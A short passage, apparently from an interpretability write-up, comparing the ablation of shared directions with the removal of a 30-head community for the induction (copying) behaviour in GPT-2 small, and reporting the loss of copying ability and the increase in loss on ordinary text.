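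Induction seems very concentrated by that measure, but the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, because many other components use the same directions. In GPT-2 small, removing the 30-head community destroyed slightly more of the copying ability than deleting the directions did (94.7% against 92.3%), and it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats instead of 1.6. For this behaviour in this model, the group of heads is the more specific target, even though it contains many more parts.
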